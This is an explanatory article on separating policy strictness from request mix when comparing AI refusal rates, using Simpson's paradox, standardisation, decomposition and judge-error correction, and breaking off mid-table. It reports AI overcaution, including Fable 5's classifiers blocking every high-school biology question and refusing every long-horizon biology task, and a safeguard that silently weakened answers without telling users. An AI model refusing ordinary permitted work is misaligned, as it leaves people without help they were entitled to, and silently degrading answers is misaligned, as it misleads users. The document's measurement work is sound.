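# Separating policy strictness from request mix when comparing refusal rates between deployments

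## Why a refusal rate does not show how strict a model is

A refusal rate is the share of requests to an AI model that the model declines to answer. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents publish these rates, and outside testers measure them. The rate depends both on how readily the model refuses any given request and on which requests its users send, so people who take a high rate as a sign of a strict model, or a low rate as a sign of a lax one, can be badly wrong. A model that mostly helps schoolchildren with fractions may refuse less often than one that mostly serves security researchers, even if its rules are stricter. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a town of mostly young people and a town of mostly old people, and several of the methods for handling it come from them.

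### One set of safeguards, many rates

Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, is a well-documented case. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. For now, a fallback can count as a refusal by Fable 5, though whether it should is a separate problem. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions.

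Independent testers encountered them far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their figures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fall back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, Fable 5 refused 9%. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks for AI agents, the evaluators put the share at about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

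Part of this spread comes from the units. Anthropic counted sessions, in which a user may send many requests, while the testers counted single questions or whole tasks. A further restriction on Fable 5, covering help with frontier AI development, came with an estimate of 0.03% of "traffic", as Fortune (2026) reported, and traffic is a different unit again. (That restriction weakened the answer without telling the user, so a count of refusals would miss it altogether.)

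The choice of unit can change a refusal rate a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that every request had a 0.25% chance of setting off a classifier, independently of the others. A session of 20 requests would then have about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.9975^20) of containing at least one fallback, and an agent's task of 170 requests would have about a 35% chance. So the launch figure and the Agents' Last Exam figure could in principle come from the same per-request rate, with no difference in subject matter. Real flags cluster, because somebody working on a virus asks about it repeatedly, and nobody outside Anthropic can properly convert between these units without knowing how strongly the flags cluster.

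Refusal rates also varied widely by subject within a single test that used the same unit throughout. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned study, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, fifteen from each of eight subjects in the academic benchmark MMLU. Its safety classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8, given the same questions as a control, answered all 120.

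The study's headline rate was 36%, or 43 of 120 questions. This rate is an average over eight subjects, which the experimenter chose to weight equally. A test with 95 mathematics questions and five on high-school biology would have produced a rate of about 5% with the same classifiers. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but chance will not explain the difference between 0 of 45 questions and 15 of 15.

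Vals AI's results show the same pattern. The firm used Opus 4.8 to answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks that this substitution mainly affected. The firm also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. According to The Batch, this scoring change lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lost points came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of that benchmark.

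In August 2026 Anthropic changed the policy itself, rewriting the rules that define which biology requests the classifier should catch and retraining the classifier on them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

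A single change like this can move the total fallback rate by very different amounts in different products. If the update removed 85% of biology fallbacks and left the rest alone, a product's total fallbacks fell by 0.85 × b, where b is the share that concerned biology before the update. In a hypothetical chat service where biology accounted for 80% of fallbacks, the total would fall by 68%. In a hypothetical programming tool where it accounted for 10%, the total would fall by 8.5%. Somebody who watched only the programming tool's refusal rate would conclude that Anthropic had hardly changed its safeguards, while somebody who watched only the chat service's would conclude that Anthropic had loosened them dramatically.

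This calculation assumes the same 85% cut in every product, which is doubtful. Developers of drug discovery tools send the kind of biology request that the classifier still catches, so their fallbacks may have dropped much less. R&D World pointed out that the 85% is a relative reduction and that Anthropic published neither an absolute false-positive rate nor the composition of its test set. When the biology company LatchBio ran the September successor, Fable 5.1, on its own benchmarks, the model refused every long-horizon task. The 85% is therefore an average over a mix of biology requests. The current version still automatically routes many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

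### Terms and an identity

A deployment is a model as served to one body of users, together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its filters and its routing. Strictness is a property of deployments more than of models. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, so the same model is deployed at two levels of strictness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions likewise calls them two configurations of one model.

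A request is all the input the system has when it responds: the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any instructions or files. The same message sent in two different conversations is therefore part of two different requests. The request mix is the distribution of requests that a deployment receives.

A deployment's policy is the rule it follows in practice, written as the probability that it refuses each possible request. This may differ from any written rules. Fable 5's policy, for example, includes all the classifier's mistakes. Policy strictness is how likely the deployment is to refuse when the request is held fixed. The crude refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, without adjustment.

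These quantities fit together exactly. Sort the requests into types, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that every request falls into one type. Write s_k for the share of requests that are of type k, and r_k for the probability that the deployment refuses a request of that type. Out of N requests, N × s_k are of type k, and the deployment refuses N × s_k × r_k of them on average. Adding up over the types and dividing by N gives

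crude refusal rate = s_1 × r_1 + s_2 × r_2 + s_3 × r_3 + …

The crude rate combines the request mix, described by the shares, with the policy, described by the refusal probabilities, and neither can be recovered from the rate alone. A deployment could have a rate of 1% because it receives only harmless requests and refuses one in a hundred of them by mistake. Another could have the same rate because it refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones, and one request in a hundred is dangerous. Changing the mix alone can move a fixed policy's crude rate anywhere between its lowest and highest refusal probabilities.

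The probability r_k is an average over the requests within type k, so it depends on which of those requests users send. If the types are broad, r_k partly reflects the request mix, and requests of the same type may not be comparable between tests. The Fable 5 figures seem to include an example. Vals AI found refusals on nearly all cybersecurity questions, while the unsigned study found none on 15 computer security questions. Zero refusals in 15 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, far below the rate Vals AI found. The study suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may target code and operations more than concepts, in which case it would block hacking tasks more often than textbook questions with the same label. The two tests also reached the model by different routes, which may explain part of the difference.

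### A laxer policy with a higher refusal rate

Suppose there are two deployments, A and B. A might be a general assistant for the public, and B a tool popular with people who test computer security. Their requests fall into three risk strata, or groups judged similarly risky: ordinary, borderline and prohibited. We assume for now that requests in the same stratum are alike in both deployments. The table gives the share of each stratum, the probability of refusal, and the refusals expected in 100,000 requests.

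| Stratum | A: share | A: refuses | A: refusals | B: share | B: refuses | B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.1% | 97 | 90% | 0.05% | 45 |
| Borderline | 2.5% | 20% | 500 | 8% | 12% | 960 |
| Prohibited | 0.5% | 90% | 450 | 2% | 85% | 1,700 |
| All requests | 100% | 1.05% | 1,047 | 100% | 2.71% | 2,705 |

B is less strict than A in every row. It refuses ordinary requests at half A's rate, borderline requests at 12% against A's 20%, and prohibited requests at 85% against A's 90%. Yet B's overall refusal rate is more than two and a half times A's, so ranking the two deployments by crude rate would wrongly make B the stricter one.

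The reversal comes from the last two rows, where B receives 8,000 borderline requests to A's 2,500, and 2,000 prohibited requests to A's 500. B's refusals of prohibited requests alone outnumber all of A's refusals. Even if B's operator stopped refusing ordinary and borderline requests altogether, B's crude rate would still be 1.70%, well above A's.

Refusal rates are especially prone to this because refusal probabilities differ much more between kinds of request than between policies. The largest difference between A and B within any stratum is eight percentage points, while the difference between an ordinary request and a prohibited one under A's policy is almost ninety. Most requests are also harmless, so crude rates are low and small changes in the mix have large relative effects. If one in every hundred of A's requests changed from ordinary to prohibited, as could happen when a news story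 makes a few users curious, A's crude rate would rise from 1.05% to about 1.95% with no change of policy.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The classic case is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined nearly 12,800 applications for autumn 1973. The university had admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination. But departments made the decisions, and women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When the researchers allowed for this, they found a small bias in favour of women.

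The Berkeley data were more mixed than the table above. Four departments admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men. Differences between real refusal policies will probably be more like those in the Berkeley data than those between A and B, with one deployment stricter on some subjects and more lenient on others.

Request type is a confounder here, as choice of department was at Berkeley. A confounder is something that differs between the deployments and also affects refusal, so it distorts the comparison. If B's users wrote longer sentences than A's, but sentence length had no effect on refusal, the difference would not distort the comparison. If prohibited requests were equally common in both deployments, they would raise both crude rates without distorting the comparison.

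### The causal question

When Simpson's paradox appears, the choice between the pooled figures and the separate ones depends on what the observer wants to know. The pooled (crude) rate is the right one for an operator working out how much capacity to reserve for fallback answers. It is also right for anyone asking how often B's users meet a refusal in practice, which is 2.71% of the time, whatever the reason.

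An observer who wants to compare strictness needs to know what B's system would have done with A's requests. This is a causal question about changing the system, including its filters and routing, while keeping the requests the same. Nobody observes the answer directly, because B's system never received A's requests. The crude rates describe A's system with A's requests and B's system with B's requests, so both the system and the requests differ between them.

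In every stratum of the running example, B is less likely than A to refuse, so B would refuse fewer requests if both systems received A's requests or both received B's. Finding how much of the gap between 1.05% and 2.71% comes from the policies and how much from the request mixes takes further calculation.

When each of two deployments is stricter than the other on some topics, which one refuses more can depend on the mix of requests used to compare them. Suppose one deployment refuses 40% of cybersecurity requests and 10% of biology requests, and another does the reverse. The first refuses more if the requests are mainly about cybersecurity but less if they are mainly about biology, so we can't say which is stricter overall without specifying the requests.

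None of this shows whether either policy is right. A policy can be stricter because it blocks more dangerous requests, more harmless ones, or both. Anthropic described Fable 5's launch safeguards as stricter than ideal, but kept them because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Someone could agree with Anthropic about how strict the safeguards were and still disagree that the risk justified them.

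If both policies received 100,000 requests with B's mix, B's policy would answer 640 more borderline requests than A's and 100 more prohibited ones. Whether the extra borderline answers justify the extra prohibited ones depends on what those requests contain and what people do with the answers. A refusal log does not record how people use the answers or any resulting harm.

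## Counting refusals the same way in both deployments

The comparison of deployments A and B assumed that refusals were counted the same way in both. Published figures often don't meet this condition, because operators and testers differ over which part of the system has to refuse, how much of the answer has to be missing, what to divide by, and who or what labels the responses. Any of these choices can change a rate by more than the gap between A's 1.05% and B's 2.71%, so it is best to settle them before adjusting for the request mix.

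### Which part of the system refused

A request can fail at several points. An input filter may block it before the model sees it. The model may decline in its own words, or an output filter may cut off an answer the model has begun to write. A router may pass the request to a weaker model, as with Fable 5's fallbacks. The operator may also have restricted the user's account.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured two of these layers separately in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and it refused 3.6%. Classifiers trained to catch chemical-weapons content then blocked another 3.4%. The whole system therefore refused about 7%, and counting only the model's own refusals would have missed almost half of that. The 3.4% leaves out requests that both layers would have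 refused, so it is not the classifiers' full block rate. Logs usually attribute those requests to whichever layer acts first.

Filter refusals are easy to miss because a program that calls a model over an API may receive a status code and no text, and the codes differ between providers. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models, lists "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for OpenAI-compatible services, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A script that recognises only one provider's code will count no filter refusals from the others.

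A comparison of policy strictness should count refusals by any layer, because strictness is a property of the whole deployment. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the rest, after adjusting for task and risk level. They attribute this to Anthropic's whole access path, including filters, noting that 99.8% of its refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". The shared code is weaker evidence than it looks, because they automatically assigned it to some responses that a filter had blocked.

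Account restrictions are the hardest layer to count. A suspended user can't send requests, so the log contains neither the requests they would have sent nor any refusals they would have received. A deployment that suspends users readily could have a low refusal rate for that reason alone.

### How much of the answer has to be missing

Weidener and colleagues sorted responses into five levels. Of all responses, 52.8% complied fully and 15.8% complied in part, with caveats. Another 1.1% were indirect refusals, which deflected or answered a narrower question, and 29.1% were direct refusals. The remaining 1.3% were non-responsive, for example because they were off topic or cut short.

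Direct and indirect refusals together make up 30.2% of responses. Adding non-responsive answers raises the rate for the same responses to 31.5%, and adding partial compliance as well raises it to 47.3%. The paper defines its headline rate inconsistently. Its methods section uses direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, which would give 30.4%, while its results use direct plus indirect refusals.

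The ranking of the 19 models hardly depended on the definition of refusal, because their strict refusal rates were spread from 0.1% to 94.6%. Two deployments with similar policies would not have such widely spread rates, so the choice of definition could change which one appears to refuse more.

Partial answers have mattered more since August 2025, when OpenAI described a new way of training its models to handle risky requests. Earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains how GPT-5 learned to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the last stage of training, the reward for each response was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both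 between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer earned nothing and a bare refusal earned little.

One example is a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks material from a distance. The older model o3 answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, pointed to safety standards, and offered to draft a checklist for equipment vendors. GPT-5 was stricter on this request, but whether its response counts as a refusal depends on the rule. Under the judge instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a partial answer is not a refusal. Under those in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an on-topic response to a harmful request is a refusal if it leaves out the actionable details.

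Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts the two were about equally safe, but among safe responses, the safe-completion model scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. A 1 is typically a hard refusal, a 2 offers only safety information or general advice, a 3 is a partial answer or a concrete alternative, and a 4 is a full answer. Someone who counts only the 1s as refusals would probably find a much lower refusal rate for the safe-completion model, while someone who counts everything below 4 might find little difference. An observer who records the full scale for both deployments can check whether the comparison holds at each cut-off.

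A model may also fail to answer because it can't do the task. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum et al., 2024) bases its classification of refusals on the distinction between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. If deployment A can open web pages and B can't, B will often tell users that it can't open a link. Counting these replies as refusals would make B look strict when it only lacks a tool. But models sometimes say they can't do a task when they are declining it because of policy. One check is to request the same operation on harmless material. If the model can translate a recipe but says it can't translate an extremist pamphlet, the obstacle is probably policy.

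People disagree about the borderline cases as well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of responses. The disputed responses included some that asked for clarification and some that stated a limitation and then gave partial help. Von Recum and colleagues handle disagreement by setting a threshold for the share of annotators who must call a response a refusal before it counts as one. With three annotators, requiring all three gives a lower refusal rate than requiring two, so both deployments need the same threshold.

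### Refusals per message, conversation or user

The request is the natural unit for comparing policies, but many published rates use larger units, including Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5. Changing the unit can reverse which deployment has the higher refusal rate. The table compares two invented deployments, one with short chats and one with long ones.

| | Short chats | Long chats |
|---|---|---|
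| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Users | 2,500 | 500 |
| Refused messages | 100 (1.0%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Conversations with a refusal | 90 (1.8%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Users who met a refusal | 75 (3.0%) | 30 (6.0%) |

The deployment with long chats refuses a smaller share of messages. But its refusal rate per conversation is nearly three times the other deployment's, and its rate per user is twice as high, because longer conversations contain more messages that could be refused.

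If refusals are counted by message, one user who rephrases a refused message ten times can add ten refusals. An agent sends the model a new request after each step, so a single instruction from a person may produce dozens of requests. Refusals also cluster within conversations, so a margin of error that treats requests as independent will be too narrow. Calculating the margin by resampling whole conversations or users accounts for this clustering.

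### Anthropic's 0.38 and 0.05

Two of the best-known refusal figures for a deployed safeguard differ on almost all of these choices. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor.

| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
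| Counts | Refusals added to the model's own | Queries that the classifiers flagged |
| Unit | Conversation | Query |
| Target | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic | 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users | Production traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |

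A conversation can contain many queries, which tends to make the older figure larger. But the older figure leaves out anything the model would have refused anyway and covers only one kind of weapon, which tends to make it smaller. The request mix may also have changed in the meantime. We can't tell the net effect from the published numbers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (Cunningham et al.) nevertheless compares the two figures directly and reports an 87% drop. The paper also contains a closer comparison. Its own version of the previous generation, also aimed at all four kinds of weapon, refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about 32%. Two intermediate systems refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. Even these figures come from systems that guarded different Claude models. The period is also unclear, because the main text describes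 a month of traffic for the final system, but an appendix says the rates come from the first week after deployment.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, where the classifiers ran on live traffic without blocking anything. It estimates the share of queries the system would have refused if blocking had not changed how users behaved. The rate covers production traffic as a whole, and the paper does not report that anyone checked whether the flagged queries were harmless, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on "harmless queries".

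The older figure is based on a small count, since 0.38% of 5,000 is 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for the public, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. I would give that little weight, because the error bars treat the rates with and without classifiers as separate proportions.

Adding classifiers can only add refusals. If both rates come from the same answers to the same conversations, then the classifiers caused the 19 extra refusals, and the uncertainty is in how well the 5,000 conversations represent the rest. In that case, the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

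The refusal rate depends even more on which system is measured than on these details. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while an improved version with a similar scope refused about 1.74%, so "the refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers" could refer to any of these numbers.

### Keyword lists and model judges

Filters leave a code in the log, but the model's own refusals have to be identified from the text of its responses. When there are thousands of responses, this is usually done with software. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes the common options: searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", using a small classifier trained on examples of refusals, or asking a general-purpose language model whether the response is a refusal. A model used this way is called a judge.

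Keyword lists miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared several methods with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases found 53 of the 94 refusals, and most of those it missed were worded indirectly. Of the responses it flagged, 93% were refusals. GPT-4o labelled 94% of all responses correctly, and a smaller judge model trained for the task was correct on 90%. Keyword lists found 57.5% of refusals in *Look Before You Steer* (2026) and 36% in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), though the second test used only 50 responses.

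A keyword list can also work well for one model and badly for another. The keyword filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) flagged 67 responses in one experiment, and a hand check confirmed 63 of them, all from Llama 3.1. The filter also flagged one response each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, both wrongly, because the flagged phrase occurred in the middle of a substantive answer.

Model judges identify indirect refusals better. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on the basic type of response in 95 of 100 cases. It also correctly identified whether the refusal was implicit in 76 of the 77 responses that people had labelled non-compliant. Agreement was lower on a harder sample in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which oversampled cases likely to confuse a judge and counted partial answers as refusals. Where its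 two judges agreed, they matched the human label in 81 of 89 cases, and in seven of the eight errors they mistook an answer for a refusal.

Changing the judge can affect a comparison between refusal rates less than it affects the rates themselves. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) replaced one judge with another, and the measured rate of unsafe compliance rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference in refusals between two experimental conditions changed only from 11.0 to 8.8 percentage points. A judge's errors cancel if it makes them about equally often on both sides, which is less likely when the two sides are different models with different styles of refusing.

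### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as not refusals. The judge's count combines the real refusals it catches with the answers it mislabels:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

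Suppose a deployment refuses 1% of 100,000 requests and the judge's sensitivity is 95%. The judge catches 950 of the 1,000 refusals. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also mislabels 495 of the 99,000 answers as refusals, and the observed rate is 1.45%. If its specificity is 99%, it mislabels 990 answers, so the observed rate is 1.94% and more than half of the responses counted as refusals are answers. Two deployments with the same true rate could differ by a third in their observed rates only because one's answers contain more caveats, which lead the judge to mislabel them.

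Real judges may do worse. The smaller judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 87.7%. With those values, a true rate of 1% would appear as about 13%. The error is probably smaller for ordinary traffic, because the test used biosecurity prompts and most everyday answers are easier to label. Measuring how much smaller would require labelling everyday answers by hand.

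Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second judge above, this gives (0.0194 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0094 / 0.94 = 1%, which is the true refusal rate.

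The observer has to estimate specificity, and when refusals are rare, a small error in that estimate can greatly distort the calculated refusal rate. Suppose the judge mislabels 10 of 1,000 hand-labelled answers as refusals. The estimated specificity is 99%, with a 95% interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives true refusal rates from about 0.1% to 1.5%. If the observed rate is lower than the estimated share of mislabelled answers, the formula gives a negative refusal rate. Estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-labelled answers.

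Measuring the judge's errors in one deployment and using them for both can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose both deployments truly refuse 1% of requests, and the judge has a specificity of 99.5% on A's answers and 99% on B's. Correcting both rates with A's error rates gives 1% for A and about 1.52% for B. B's rate looked 34% higher than A's before the correction, and it looks 52% higher afterward.

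Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real data on models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. With shared error rates, the corrected estimate made it 33 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the same formula gave a difference near zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. Errors this large are unlikely for refusals, because Fiedler's judge was close to guessing on one of the models and the refusal judges above are much better, but sharing error rates can still bias the comparison.

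The error rates also have to use the same unit as the refusal rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, used a sensitivity measured per type of failure, but the correction needed one measured per conversation turn, so the corrected figures are only rough illustrations. According to the study, when an insensitive judge reports no failures and there are no human labels, that result puts no useful limit on the true failure rate.

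A better use of human effort is to label separate samples of the responses the judge flagged and those it did not, in each deployment. In the example with an observed rate of 1.94%, the observer could label 500 of the 1,940 flagged responses and 2,000 of the 98,060 others. About 245 of the first group would be refusals, and perhaps one of the second. The estimated refusal rate is then 0.0194 × 245/500 + 0.9806 × 1/2,000, or about 1.0%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.9% to 1.3%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many refusals the judge missed. The labellers should use the same rules for both deployments and, as far as the text allows, should not know which deployment a response came from.

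## Adjusting logged refusal rates for the request mix

An observer who has both deployments' logs can estimate how A's system would have treated B's requests, and how B's system would have treated A's. The logs must record what each request contained and whether it was refused, using the same rules for counting refusals in both deployments. If the observer can sort the requests into strata whose members are alike across the two deployments, the estimates take only a few multiplications. Most of the difficulty is in the sorting, because a short list of strata rarely captures everything in a request's text that affects refusal.

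### Standardised refusal rates

Direct standardisation combines one deployment's refusal probabilities with a stated reference mix. For A's policy on B's mix, the observer multiplies A's refusal probability in each stratum by that stratum's share of B's requests, and adds up:

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 3.49%

The same calculation for B's policy on A's mix gives 0.77%. Together with the two crude rates, this makes four figures.

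| | A's request mix | B's request mix |
|---|---|---|
| A's policy | 1.05% | 3.49% |
| B's policy | 0.77% | 2.71% |

Each column compares the two policies on the same mix.

The standardised rates are less certain than the size of the logs suggests, because they depend heavily on the rarer strata. If A's log holds 100,000 independent requests, the 3.49% has a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. With 5,000 requests, the margin would be about 0.6 points, since only about 125 of them would be borderline and 25 prohibited.

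Indirect standardisation compares the number of requests that B refused with the number that A's policy would have refused. B refuses 2,705 of 100,000 requests, and A's refusal probabilities applied to B's mix predict 3,490, so the ratio is 0.775. The observer needs B's mix and its total number of refusals, but not which requests B refused, which helps when B's operator discloses only the totals.

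Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace both methods to the actuary Neison, who presented them to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. He was answering a paper from the previous month that compared districts by average age at death, and he apparently worked out the methods over Christmas.

The indirect method can mislead when there are more than two deployments. Suppose a third deployment, C, has B's policy and A's mix. It refuses 774 requests in 100,000 where A's probabilities predict 1,047, a ratio of 0.739. B's ratio is 0.775, although B and C have the same policy, because each ratio depends on its own deployment's mix. With B's policy, a deployment that received only ordinary requests would have a ratio of 0.5, and one that received only prohibited requests would have a ratio of 0.94. The statistician Udny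 Yule made this objection in 1934 and, as Keiding and Clayton recount, called the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all". Applying every policy to one reference mix avoids this problem when ranking several deployments.

### Splitting the gap into two effects

B's crude rate is 1.66 percentage points higher than A's. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a gap into a part due to different rates and a part due to different populations. For refusals, with s for a stratum's share and r for its refusal probability, the two parts are

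policy effect = sum over strata of (r in B − r in A) × (s in A + s in B) / 2

mix effect = sum over strata of (s in B − s in A) × (r in A + r in B) / 2

They always add up to the gap. The table gives each stratum's contribution in percentage points. Some columns don't add exactly because of rounding.

| Stratum | Policy effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Borderline | −0.42 | +0.88 |
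| Prohibited | −0.06 | +1.31 |
| Total | −0.53 | +2.19 |

B's more lenient policy lowers its refusal rate by about half a percentage point, and its riskier mix raises it by more than two points. About four-fifths of the policy effect comes from borderline requests, so an observer with limited time should read those first. The mix effect is harder to assign to individual strata because one stratum's share of requests can't rise unless another's falls.

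### The choice of reference mix

Kitagawa's formula compares the policies on the average of the two mixes. Comparing them on A's mix instead gives a policy effect of 0.77 − 1.05 = −0.27 points (calculated before rounding) and a mix effect of +1.93. On B's mix, the policy effect is −0.79 and the mix effect is +2.44. The formula's policy effect of −0.53 is the average of −0.27 and −0.79.

The relevant figure depends on the purpose of the comparison. If A's operator is considering switching to B's system, it is −0.27, because A's users would still send A's requests. For B's operator considering A's system, it is the figure calculated with B's mix. If the purpose is only to measure how far apart the two policies are, there is no reason to prefer either mix.

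The choice of request mix has little effect on the relative difference here. B's policy refuses 26% fewer requests than A's policy on A's mix and 22% fewer on B's mix. The difference in percentage points is larger on B's mix because B receives more of the requests on which the policies disagree.

The choice can also change the direction of the effect. Take the two deployments described earlier, one refusing 40% of cybersecurity requests and 10% of biology requests, and the other the reverse. Suppose the first one's requests are 80% cybersecurity and 20% biology, and the second one's mix is the reverse. Both crude rates are then 34%. On the first mix, the second policy's refusal rate is 18 points lower than the first's. On the second mix, it is 18 points higher. The average policy effect is therefore zero, even though the two policies' refusal rates differ by 30 points in each subject.

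Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression version of the same idea that economists apply to wage gaps. In 139 subsets of intensive-care records, they split the difference between men's and women's death rates into a part explained by the patients' measurements on admission and an unexplained part. Changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer.

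Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The more flexible model still had more significant reversals, so better prediction doesn't remove the problem. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report the result for both reference groups, because an average can hide two results with opposite signs. For refusals, that means publishing all four figures in the two-by-two table.

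### When strata are too coarse

This adjustment assumes that requests in the same stratum are alike in both deployments. If they aren't, finer strata can reverse the result. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared 341 deaths among doctors with the number expected from the mortality of other men of the same ages. The expected number was 301 using rates for the whole of Denmark, so doctors seemed less healthy than other men. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, it rose to 392, and doctors seemed healthier. Westergaard sensibly advised dividing the data further until the result stopped changing, but this only tests divisions that the data allow.

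Chatbot logs can be used to test strata in a case where the policy is known to be the same. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in 354,127 conversations with 15 models, mainly to study how users react to being refused. Some of the conversations come from WildChat, from which Kireyev drew two pools for each of three OpenAI models, one of general traffic and one enriched with risky messages. Each model was a single dated snapshot, so the policy effect between its two pools should be close to zero.

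OpenAI's moderation model had scored the first message of each conversation for risk. The table treats all messages that scored above 0.01 as one stratum and counts refusals in the first reply. The last two columns use labels from a second judge, the open model WildGuard.

| Model | General | Enriched | General, second judge | Enriched, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 178 of 9,844 (1.8%) | 2,994 of 20,690 (14.5%) | no count | 3,812 (18.4%) |
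| GPT-4o-mini | 978 of 7,348 (13.3%) | 766 of 19,231 (4.0%) | 339 (4.6%) | 856 (4.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 540 of 5,822 (9.3%) | 1,952 of 14,966 (13.0%) | 731 (12.6%) | 2,019 (13.5%) |

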